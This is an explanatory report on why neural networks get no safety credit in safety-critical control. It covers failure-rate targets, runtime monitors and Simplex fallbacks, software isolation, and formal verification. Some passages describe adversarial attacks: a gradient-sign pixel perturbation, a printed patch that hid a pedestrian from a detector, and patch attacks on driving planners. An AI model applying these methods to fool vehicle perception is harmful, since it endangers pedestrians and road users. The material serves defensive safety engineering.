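# Why neural networks are distrusted by default in safety-critical control, and how isolating them differs from verifying and testing them

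## Safety-critical control and where a neural network enters it

A control system is safety-critical if its incorrect behaviour can kill or injure people, or wreck the machine it controls. Examples include autopilots, railway signalling, nuclear shutdown systems and the brakes of a modern car, and computers have run many such systems for decades. Engineers use the word "plant" for the physical thing being controlled, such as a car, an aircraft, a robot arm or a laboratory pendulum on a cart. Companies have recently begun to put deep neural networks into safety-critical systems, largely because these networks handle camera images far better than hand-written programs do. Safety engineers disagree about how far to rely on them.

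### The control loop

An automatic controller works in a loop that repeats many times a second. Sensors measure the plant and its surroundings. Software combines the readings into a state estimate, a set of numbers that describes the present situation, such as position, speed, and distance to nearby objects. The controller computes a command from that estimate, and the actuators (motors, valves, brakes) carry it out. The plant moves, and the sensors measure again.

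Take a car travelling at 60 km/h towards a pedestrian who has stepped into the road. The European Commission, in its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, requires the car to avoid this collision at speeds up to 60 km/h if nothing hides the pedestrian and the pedestrian crosses at no more than 5 km/h. For a closely related case, a road user who moves into the car's path, the same rules assume a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds to begin braking and a further 0.3 seconds for the braking to reach full strength. With speed v, deceleration β, starting delay ρ and build-up time τ, the car can still stop if the time to collision is at least

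v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), that comes to 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres of road. The controller has to compare the distance in the state estimate with those 27 metres and brake before the pedestrian is closer than that.

It also has to do so on time. If the brake command arrives half a second late, the car travels another 8 metres at full speed and reaches the pedestrian at 36 km/h. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues use a self-driving car's braking command as their example of an output that can be dangerous merely because it is late.

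A neural network can enter this loop at perception or at the choice of command. In perception, it turns camera images into a list of objects with their positions, and a conventional controller then applies something like the stopping formula. In choosing the command, it takes the state estimate and outputs the steering angle or brake pressure directly. Biondi and colleagues allow for both uses in their design. A single network can also do both jobs, taking in images and outputting commands.

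The network's position affects how its mistakes can be caught. If a perception network leaves the pedestrian out of the state estimate, even a flawless controller will command no braking, because the estimate shows a clear road. Independent code could catch this mistake only if it had another source of information about the road. If the estimate is correct but a command network still outputs no braking, a few lines of independent code could catch the mistake using values already in the system (25 metres, 16.7 m/s, brake off).

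### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Each of its basic units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and one more constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Many such units form a layer, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and a network with many layers is called "deep". An image network may have millions of weights. Its first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and its last layer might output, for each region of the image, a number between 0 and 1 that people interpret as the network's score for "pedestrian".

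Training sets those weights. In the commonest method, engineers collect a large number of examples that pair an input with the wanted answer, such as photographs in which people have drawn a box round every pedestrian. The weights start at random values. A training program runs some examples through the network, measures with a single number L, the loss, how far the outputs lie from the wanted answers, and computes how L would change if each weight w went up or down slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

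w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After a great many repetitions the outputs match the examples closely and, with luck and good data, match new inputs of the same kind too. For networks that choose commands, engineers may replace the wanted answers with recordings of a human driver, or with a score for how well the car did in simulation. The weights still move by small steps towards a better number.

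Engineers choose a neural network's layers, training examples and loss, but training sets the weights, so nobody writes down the network's rules. A reviewer can check each of the three terms in the stopping formula above against the physics of braking. A network that outputs brake commands contains no such formula. Its rule for when to brake exists only as the joint effect of all its weights, and training constrains that effect only at the examples. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the inner workings of such components as the product of experiment on a large but limited set of examples, and as opaque to the detailed understanding that safety engineers usually depend on.

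### Faults, failures, hazards and assurance

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard engineering terms failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the system's behaviour departs from what it should be. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a broken wire, a coding mistake or an omission in the specification. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

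In the braking example, the fault is whatever in the trained weights produces the wrong output for, say, a person in a dark coat beside a parked trailer. It stays dormant until such a person appears. Unlike a fault in ordinary software, which can eventually be traced to a line of code, it is spread over the weights and has no obvious location. The error is a state estimate with no pedestrian in it, and the failure is that the car does not brake. A component's failure is also a fault in the system around it, so a wrong output is a failure of the network but only a fault for the car, which may still be able to handle it.

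A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as closing on a pedestrian with the brakes off. Hazards can arise without a component failing. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst accidents came from unexpected interactions among components that each worked as specified. They still focus on failures of single components because they consider present machine-learning components unreliable enough to be a significant source of trouble by themselves.

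Assurance is the work of justifying a claim that failures will stay below a stated rate. A team that halves the error rate of its pedestrian detector has improved it, but has no assurance until it can give good reasons why failures will not exceed some bound. In high-stakes industries, these reasons usually take the form of an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence through intermediate claims to a claim about the whole system.

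Two strategies keep failures rare. Fault avoidance means keeping faults out of the system through careful requirements, rigorous design and thorough checking. Fault tolerance means accepting that faults are present and stopping the errors they cause before these become failures. Aviation relies on both. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airliners, tells manufacturers in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) to assume that any single element may fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. This is why airliners have a second engine and duplicate hydraulics.

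Computer-based control, however, has traditionally put fault avoidance before fault tolerance. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that designers mostly reserve fault tolerance for hardware and aim for a design with almost no serious faults. For machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby put fault tolerance first, because they think fault avoidance requires a level of understanding that is out of reach at present. Fault tolerance works only if somebody can state what counts as unsafe, because otherwise the system cannot recognise an error. This looks easy enough for the braking car, where a small conventional program could monitor distance and speed and apply the brakes when the network does not. The Simplex architecture generalises this idea by joining an untrusted controller to a simple backup and a monitor that switches between them.

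A last resort is to make the failure harmless. A faulty train can stop on the track, but an aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state, and a car in the fast lane of a motorway has only a poor one.

### How rare the failures must be

Certification rules for airliners require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is catastrophic if it would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this definition into a failure rate. All the aircraft of a modern type together make about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, averaging 90 minutes each, for a total of 1.5 × 10⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁹ hours. A failure not expected even once in that time must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This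 figure is good only to an order of magnitude, because at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of failures is 0.15 at the low end of the range of hours and 1.5 at the high end.

The FAA traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s and the British airworthiness requirements that followed. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

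The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to one failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, and not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA adds that such values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation showing 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A manufacturer also cannot normally use a very low probability to justify a design in which a single failure brings the aircraft down.

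Cars have a much worse safety record. In the United States, about 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and the rate of fatal accidents is a little over 10 per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target ten times better for self-driving cars, at most one death per billion miles, which they round to around 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average speed of 30 mph. But a billion miles at that speed takes 33 million hours, so the target is closer to 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A car that just met 10⁻⁷ would be only about three times safer than the present average.

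The European Commission reaches the same figure by different reasoning. It bases its indicative criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market, 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) acknowledges in its guidance that the figure ignores how well careful and competent drivers perform, although under the regulation manufacturers should consider this where data exist. The JRC also suggests that manufacturers may take into account the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that the criteria might well become stricter over time.

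That tolerance may turn out to be very low. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, thought a tenfold improvement far from enough, because Germany has some 3,200 road deaths a year and even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. On this view, Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Based on the American figures, that would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, a rate comparable to aviation's or lower.

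Even without Diess's argument, the gap between cars and aircraft is smaller than it appears from the exponents. The 10⁻⁷ for a car covers the whole vehicle, and the allowance for all of an airliner's systems together was also 10⁻⁷, though one airliner accident kills far more people. The car's allowance covers hardware failures, cyberattacks and situations the designers did not foresee, as well as a perception network's misreadings, so the network's own share must be smaller than 10⁻⁷.

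Testing alone cannot demonstrate rates like these, because it would take too many failure-free hours. Aircraft manufacturers meet them by examining the design until they have strong grounds to believe that it contains few or no faults, and they use tests and service experience to support that belief. A trained network has very little design to examine. Bloomfield and Rushby arrange the possible responses on a spectrum by how much the safety argument relies on the network behaving well, from entirely to not at all. Engineers can try to justify confidence in the network itself, to the rate that the plant requires, or they can build a system that stays safe without that confidence.

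## The argument for giving a network no safety credit

Engineers take "credit" for a component when their safety argument for the whole system relies on that component behaving well. If the argument for a car includes the claim that its pedestrian detector misses at most one pedestrian in ten thousand, the designers are taking credit for the detector and must provide evidence for that figure. Some engineers prefer to give a neural network no credit at all, whatever its record. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for a laboratory pendulum and a small rover. It describes neural networks as untrustworthy "by nature" and "by definition".

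### What zero credit means

Suppose a network issues λ commands per hour that would kill somebody if the actuators carried them out, and the rest of the system fails to stop a fraction p of them. The network then causes about λp fatal accidents per hour. If the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the team takes credit for the network by justifying a claim that λ is at most 10⁻³, then p can be as large as 10⁻⁴. A team that takes no credit has no value of λ to use, so it must show that the plant stays safe whatever commands the network issues, in whatever order. The accident rate it can claim is then the failure rate of the trusted parts alone.

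A network is "untrusted" in this sense, and gets zero safety credit, when nobody has shown it to be either safe or unsafe to the rate that the plant requires. This is much more common than having shown that a network is unsafe. If tests reveal that a network brakes too late, the team should repair or remove it. An untrusted network can still be reliable, because reliability concerns how often a component fails, and the network may well fail less often than anything else in the car.

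Designers who give a network no safety credit get some protection against attack without having to assume malice. A plant that stays safe under any sequence of commands also stays safe when an intruder has taken over the network's computer and is choosing the commands.

### Bought-in software of uncertain origin

Engineers faced this problem before anyone put neural networks into cars. A company building a control system often wants to use an operating system, a compiler or a graphics library that somebody else wrote for another purpose and that has few design records. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)* summarises a study of such software that Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome made for the UK Health and Safety Executive in 2001. Makers of medical devices also use the abbreviation SOUP. According to LIMSWiki's *Software of unknown pedigree*, the standard IEC 62304 applies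 it to generally available software not developed for the device, and to older software without adequate development records.

Bishop and colleagues recommend that designers list the dangerous failures of each bought-in part and limit their effects. Designers can isolate the part from the rest of the system, or put it inside a "wrapper" that restricts which of the part's features other software can use and checks the part's results. They can also add external safety checks, interlocks, and a watchdog that detects when the software has locked up. Most of the measures engineers now propose for neural networks are on this list. Bloomfield, who also worked on the 2001 study, and Rushby describe their approach to machine learning as very similar to the one for bought-in software.

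But bought-in software could also earn credit. Bishop and colleagues allow designers to omit run-time defences if they can produce evidence that the probability of failure is acceptably low. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003) describe a programme that qualified existing software for a new safety application by analysing its code, reviewing its operating history and design documents, and stress-testing it. The amount of evidence needed depends on the application. One example in the SOUP paper is an expert system that runs on Microsoft Windows and advises factories on explosive dusts. Its safety target was at most one dangerous result per 100 to 1,000 consultations, and the listed defence against a Windows failure was that the user would notice the crash or freeze, which would not be an adequate defence in a car travelling at 60 km/h.

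### A spotless record and a small network

Take a network that has driven a fleet of cars for 100 million hours without causing an accident. Does it still deserve no credit? The theory that Bishop and colleagues use for bought-in software suggests that it might deserve a good deal. If a program started with N faults, and fails d times on average before somebody fixes each one, then after a usage time t its mean time to failure (MTTF) is at least

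MTTF ≥ e·t / (N·d),

where e is 2.718. With ten initial faults, each fixed at its first failure, 100 million hours of use give a mean time to failure of at least 27 million hours. That would satisfy a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Nobody knows what value of N to put into the formula for a trained network, because its faults are spread over the weights and cannot be counted. N may be very large, since Bloomfield and Rushby report that difficult situations on the road do not seem to become fewer as developers work through them. A programmer can correct one line of a program and leave the rest alone, whereas retraining a network may change every weight. Bishop and colleagues warn that an upgrade with new functions brings a new set of faults, after which only the time since the upgrade counts. A retrained network looks more like such an upgrade than like a corrected program, so much of the 100 million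 hours would belong to a version that is no longer on the road.

These are reasons to doubt that the record supports a bound of 10⁻⁷, but it still indicates how often the fallback controller will have to take over. Bloomfield and Rushby are willing to rely on modest confidence in a network for this purpose, because emergency braking is tolerable once a year but not every hour. For safety, they rely on the conventionally engineered fallback.

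The other hard case is a network small enough to verify, such as a controller with a few dozen units and four inputs, and a mathematical proof that its output is acceptable for every input it can receive. In practice, hardly anyone holds that networks are untrustworthy by definition, which would make such a proof irrelevant. Biondi and colleagues make their assumption about complex networks only, and they suggest that a simpler, fully verifiable network might serve as the monitor, the part of the system that needs the most trust. Nesti and colleagues mention that engineers can train a network to estimate the recoverable set, and they advise certifying its behaviour in some way before it goes into the monitor. Both groups let a network earn credit, so the default is better understood as a presumption that sufficient evidence can overturn.

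Sufficient evidence would have to cover more than the network's weights. A proof about a network applies to a mathematical function, and a computer still has to evaluate that function correctly and on time. The small controller would still be untrusted if it ran on an ordinary Linux installation next to a large uncertified library. To earn safety credit, it would have to run in the trusted domain, on software that meets the same standards as the rest of that domain.

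In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban considers choosing a less powerful algorithm because its safety properties can be verified. He thinks this is almost impossible at present for complicated tasks. Even where it works, he expects the architecture will still need to detect and contain faults.

### The premises

The argument for zero credit, and for building a system around it, has four premises:

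1. A function whose failure can kill needs a justified bound on how often it fails.
2. Engineers can justify such a bound only if they understand the design, because testing without that understanding would take infeasibly long.
3. Nobody understands a trained network well enough.
4. A simpler, trusted part of the system can keep the plant safe whatever the network does.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that the network gets no safety credit. Anyone who accepted them but rejected premise 4 would have to keep networks out of safety-critical control. Engineers can use a network only if the trusted part exists and is good enough for their plant.

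The need for a justified bound is the least disputed of these claims, although industries differ in how strict the bound must be and what evidence they accept. These differences are a matter of certification rules, which are discussed near the end of the report.

The claim about understanding and testing generalises from what aircraft manufacturers do. Without good reasons to believe that a design contains few faults, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 115,000 years of testing on one system. The main question about corner-case testing is whether cleverer tests could make up for missing understanding.

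Two lines of research challenge the claim that nobody understands networks well enough. One tries to find out what particular groups of units inside a network represent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress here but consider it some way short of the understanding that assurance requires. Serban adds that an interpretation produced after the fact is not the rule the network uses to compute its output, so a sensible-looking explanation does not guarantee sensible behaviour. The other line, formal verification, is covered in the next section. It challenges the claim more directly, because a proof that covers every input could replace an engineer's understanding.

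For the trusted part to be good enough, several things must be true. The network's software must not be able to corrupt or delay the trusted software, which is the problem of isolation. The monitor must detect danger while the fallback controller can still avert it. The combination must work on real machines, and there are some measurements of this. Finally, the monitor must get its information from somewhere, which is awkward when only another neural network can supply it.

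### Wrong outputs

Nesti and colleagues give three reasons to distrust neural networks: they produce wrong outputs, they run on software that is open to attack, and their outputs arrive after unpredictable delays. A better network would remove only the wrong outputs, because the other two problems concern the computer it runs on.

Networks are most likely to give wrong outputs when conditions differ from those in training. A change between training and use in the kinds of inputs a system receives, or in how often it receives each kind, is called a distribution shift. Training constrains a network only at the training examples, so nothing ensures sensible outputs after such a shift. Biondi and colleagues give the example of a May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla under automated control hit a tractor-semitrailer.

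*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured the effect of one such shift on SparseDrive, a network that plans a car's path from sensor data. The network was trained only on recordings made in Boston, then run on recordings from three districts of Singapore, with no artificial disturbance of the images. In Boston, 0.01% of the planned paths would have ended in a collision. In Singapore, the rate was about ten to fifty times higher, at 0.10% in Queenstown, 0.45% in One-North and 0.51% in Holland Village. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore.

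The researchers were mainly interested in a method that adjusts the network while it is running. It reversed between 8% and 45.5% of the increase in collisions, which left every Singapore district well above the Boston level. The experiment is harsher than normal use, because nobody would move a car from Boston to a country that drives on the left without retraining its network. But it shows that a network's excellent collision figure on familiar roads may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

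A second source of shift does not appear in recordings. A network that plans from recorded drives starts each step from the position that a competent human driver had reached. When the network controls the car, its small errors move the car to positions that no recording contains, and from there it makes larger errors. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, for example, the network receives a slightly unfamiliar view and has had little practice at steering back. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) identifies this accumulation of errors as a cause of the gap between performance on recordings and in control. It adds that a network trained to imitate recorded driving never receives feedback on the consequences of its own actions.

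To measure the effect of a shift, researchers have to hold everything else constant. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, does this with pairs of routes. Each route with an unfamiliar appearance, layout or behaviour is paired with one at the same place that has an equivalent traffic situation but no shift, so the difference in score reflects the shift and not the difficulty of the junction. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of networks that learn to predict how traffic will evolve, also reports strong results in familiar conditions and sharp declines outside them. Its recommendations include fallback policies and safety monitors, so people who develop these networks propose much the same remedy as safety engineers.

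An adversarial input is a wrong answer that somebody has engineered. An attacker can turn the training calculation on the input x, leaving the weights alone and raising the loss L:

x ← x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x),

where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. If a unit sums n inputs with weights w₁ to wₙ, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With hundreds of thousands of pixel values, that total can be large even if no person could see the difference in any one pixel.

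Changing pixels in this way requires access to the camera's output, but a physical attack needs only a printed pattern, or "patch", placed in front of the camera. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers printed a patch on a sheet of A4 paper, fixed it to a pedestrian's chest and filmed the person with a phone from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with a score above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it carried the patch. The blank sheet rules out the paper itself as the cause, but this was a simple, low-speed trial, and the researchers could not hold light and background exactly constant.

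Attacks on whole driving systems have had more mixed results. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports tests of patches against networks that generate and score candidate paths, using recorded drives from a benchmark called NAVSIM. On one representative drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the planned path off the road or into the wrong direction of travel. Over a larger set of drives, one planner, GTRS-Dense, was fairly insensitive to the patches, and its overall score fell by at most 3.3%. The researchers attribute this small drop to the difficulty of finding one patch that works everywhere rather than to general robustness, because the planner's performance fell substantially when they altered the images digitally. The collision result is some comfort for the architectural approach, because a conventional distance check is best at preventing frontal collisions, provided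 that it has a sensor the patch does not fool.

Adversarial inputs also weaken the case for safety credit. A failure rate per hour describes how often dangerous inputs arise without anyone choosing them. If somebody is choosing the inputs, the rate depends on how many people try and how determined they are, so a long record from before the attacks began does not bound it.

### The software underneath

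A trained network is a list of numbers, and running it takes a lot of other software. Developers normally use a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which calls on third-party libraries and drivers for a graphics processor (GPU). All of it runs on a general-purpose (or "rich") operating system such as Linux or Android. Nesti and colleagues note that the frameworks' developers did not follow the programming practices of safety-critical or security-critical work. Biondi and colleagues point to a conflict with coding standards such as MISRA, a set of rules that car makers use to keep critical code analysable.

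Bloomfield and Rushby describe a requirement, called innocuity, that helps to explain why such software is hard to certify. Developers must show that any code not derived from the system's requirements has no unacceptable effect. Their example is a program that needs a few trigonometric functions and brings in an entire mathematics library. A network needs only a small set of arithmetic operations, but it brings in the framework, its dependencies, the GPU driver and an operating system. Its developers would have to show that all of the unused code is harmless too.

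Any of this code may contain a flaw that an intruder can exploit, and the rich operating system may also be connected to the internet. An intruder who gains control of it can replace the network's output without having to fool the network. He can also attack the steering software directly if it runs in the same unprotected environment. Accidental faults can do similar damage. A library that writes to the wrong part of memory could corrupt the network's output or a neighbouring program, even if the network's weights were perfect.

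Biondi and colleagues explain that in most cases the drivers for high-performance cameras, communication buses and GPUs exist only for rich operating systems, which makes it hard to move the network onto a small certified one. Their design therefore leaves the network on a rich operating system and prevents it from accessing the actuators.

The evidence that the software is vulnerable to attack is of a different kind from the evidence that networks produce wrong outputs. Nesti and colleagues argue from the software's size and origin, and cite no count of vulnerabilities or record of attacks on vehicles. Their argument is enough to justify giving the software no safety credit, because whoever wants credit has to supply the evidence, but it would not support an estimate of how likely an attack is.

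### Late outputs

A controller with a deadline needs a bound on its slowest response, but frameworks and GPUs are designed for a good average. Nesti and colleagues explain that a GPU makes the average response much shorter but individual response times highly variable, especially when several networks share the GPU. The networks then compete for caches, buses and memory banks, so the time one network takes depends on what the others are doing. Biondi and colleagues add that some accelerators cannot interrupt a computation to let a more urgent one go first. Manufacturers also publish little about how GPUs work internally, which makes the worst case hard to calculate.

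A network can have a good average processing time and still be dangerously slow on rare occasions. Suppose it processes 25 images a second and normally takes 30 milliseconds for each, but takes half a second for one image in ten million. The delay hardly changes the average, and a test of a million images would probably miss it. Yet a car processes ten million images in only 111 hours of driving, so one driven for an hour a day would experience the delay about three times a year. Most of these delays would do no harm, but one that happened as a pedestrian stepped into the road could make the car brake half a second too late.

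Variable delay, like missed deadlines, can upset an otherwise sound control loop. A controller for an unstable plant such as an inverted pendulum computes its command for the position the sensors measured. If the command takes effect late, the pendulum has already moved, and the correction may be too small or even push the wrong way.

Of the three grounds, timing is the easiest to deal with. Many networks carry out the same sequence of arithmetic for every input, so variation in their execution time comes largely from the platform. Biondi and colleagues propose software that schedules the networks predictably, and they favour programmable chips called FPGAs, on which a network's execution time can be very regular. A late output is also simple to detect, because a watchdog in the trusted domain needs only a clock and a deadline, whereas a monitor for wrong outputs needs some information about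 what the right ones would be.

### Why verification and testing drop out of the design

Formal verification and corner-case testing both aim to find out whether the network itself is reliable. Papers on the architectural approach tend to mention these methods early and then set them aside, for reasons that differ in kind and strength.

Biondi and colleagues, writing in 2019–2020, claim that verification and testing are not feasible alternatives to isolating a neural network. In their view, verification does not scale to modern networks. Testing does, but it requires a great deal of computation, and nobody knows how to choose test cases that give meaningful guarantees. They therefore assume that complex networks are untrustworthy and design around them. They still think that testing can reduce the number of faults the rest of the system has to handle, and that verification may work for small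 components.

The later work from the same research group in Pisa is less explicit. In the 2025 preprint *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues define verification and testing, then leave both out because they focus on architecture and consider networks untrustworthy by nature. The 2026 journal version repeats the passage almost word for word and refers readers to a 2020 survey by Huang and colleagues for further discussion.

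This is a reasonable choice of scope for a paper about architecture, but it should not count as new evidence that verification is infeasible. The earlier paper made a factual claim about the methods of its time, which can go out of date, and the later paper neither renews nor revises that claim. Treating the phrase "by nature" as a finding also risks circular reasoning. Networks would then be untrustworthy because nobody has verified them, and verification would be irrelevant because networks are untrustworthy.

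A stronger reason is that verifying the network would not be enough, even if somebody managed it. A proof about a network does not cover the operating system that delivers the images, the library that multiplies the matrices or how long the computation takes, so two of the three grounds for distrust would remain.

The gap extends to the arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the network that researchers verify, a function of real numbers, from the one that a computer runs. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different hardware may add a network's products in different orders, and the same hardware may not always use the same one. The paper mainly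 warns that an attacker could build a network that behaves well in the verified form but misbehaves only on a particular kind of machine, without needing a special input to trigger it.

A proof about conventional braking software is insufficient in much the same way as a proof about a network. It covers neither the operating system nor, in general, the timing, so engineers use a certified operating system and analyse the worst-case execution time separately, without dismissing the proof as useless. The insufficiency of a proof is therefore a good reason to isolate a verified network or run it on better software, but a poor reason to leave it unverified. The case for giving the network itself no credit still depends on whether verification and testing are infeasible for networks of useful size.

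### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on systems that contain machine learning. From the "dependability" perspective, engineers put as little trust as possible in the learned components and guard them with simpler systems, some of which conventional methods can assure to a high level. From the "trustworthiness" perspective, they try to assure the learned components themselves through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination. The names are slightly confusing because specialists in dependability normally treat the two words as synonyms.

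Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw the same contrast in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and firmly favor safe use. They want engineers to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside, because they believe that attempts to make the components trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. They also observe that reliance on trustworthy components tends to grow as AI makes up more of the system. This is understandable, since less conventional engineering is then left to check the AI.

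An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace can be at the zero-credit end of the spectrum between the two perspectives. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is about to leave the block. The network can fly badly inside the block without making the aircraft unsafe.

Serban describes an intermediate arrangement in which the system accepts some of a network's outputs and rejects others. If a drone's vision network reports a bird at an altitude where no birds fly, the system can reject the report using the altimeter reading alone. The network remains responsible for the reports that nothing else can check. At the opposite extreme from giving no credit, the designers claim full credit for the network and provide no guard.

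Partial credit is harder to calculate than the formula λp suggests, because multiplying λ by p assumes that the guard is no more likely to fail when the network fails than at other times. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate such independence to a high level, and no strong reason to believe in it, because some scenes are hard to interpret. Two systems that each fail once in 10⁴ demands might fail together once in 10⁸ demands if their failures are independent, or nearly once in 10⁴ if the same scenes cause both to fail.

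The best argument for working on the network itself is that a guard cannot cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly perceive other road users without machine learning, and they conclude that both perspectives are needed. A simple guard without machine learning, such as radar linked to emergency braking, deals with only some of the hazards. They cite a classification of 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers that needed 37 categories, and forward collisions make up only some of these accidents. For any hazard that the guard cannot detect, p equals 1 and the accident rate is λ, which only a better network can reduce. Giving the network zero credit might even do harm here, if it led a company to neglect the network because its quality no longer appeared in the safety argument.

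A better network can also recognise danger earlier and respond more gently than a last-second brake. Frequent hard braking annoys passengers and may endanger the cars behind. Engineers have allowed bought-in software to earn credit through evidence, so someone who holds this view can ask why a network with good enough evidence should be an exception.

This is a strong argument for improving networks, and Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such improvements as good practice. But the argument does not supply the missing bound. If p is 1, λ must be very small, but that requirement does not help anyone show that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby report that techniques for guaranteeing robustness against small input changes work only for relatively simple systems, not for a self-driving car's object detector. Robustness would not be enough anyway, because a network can be consistently wrong about a scene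 and all its small variations.

How practical it is to give a network no safety credit depends on which hazards a trusted part can detect on its own, and this varies from system to system. A pendulum's safety depends on a few angles and speeds that ordinary sensors measure, while a car's depends on what is in the road. Designers can sometimes change the task to require less perception. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track instead of having it share the road with other vehicles and pedestrians.

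## Formal verification: what it proves about a network and why it is set aside

A test runs a network on one input, so a million successful tests still leave nearly all possible inputs untried. Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. Engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y,

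where f is the function that the network computes. The verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or runs out of time.

For a network that chooses brake commands, X could contain every state in which the car is travelling at 60 km/h with a pedestrian less than 27 metres ahead, and Y every command that applies the brakes fully. For an image classifier, researchers usually take one photograph and let X contain every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel value. Y then contains the outputs that give the correct label the highest score. A network with this property is locally robust around that photograph, so no adversarial change within that limit can alter the label it assigns.

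### How a verifier works

Take a network with one input and two units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU is the usual name for the function that replaces negative values with zero. Let X be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the property be y ≤ 1.5. The property is true, because this network simply computes the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on X.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then so does −x, and each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent, although x cannot be 1 and −1 at the same time.

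Splitting X at 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so y ≤ 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so y ≤ 1 again. The two halves cover X, so this proves that y ≤ 1 for every x in X.

Linear bound propagation, the method behind the leading verifiers, can sometimes avoid the split by using straight lines instead of intervals. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output never rises above the line that joins the two ends of its graph:

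ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer, so the final bound is often too loose and the verifier still has to split.

A unit is "decided" if its input keeps the same sign over the whole of X. It then either always outputs zero or always passes its input through. Once every unit is decided, the network is a linear function and easy to check exactly. Each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so n undecided units can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. Branch and bound tries to check far fewer. It splits the problem in two, computes bounds for each half, discards a half if its bounds prove the property, and splits what remains. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025),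 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools have converged on combining bound propagation with branch and bound, running on GPUs.

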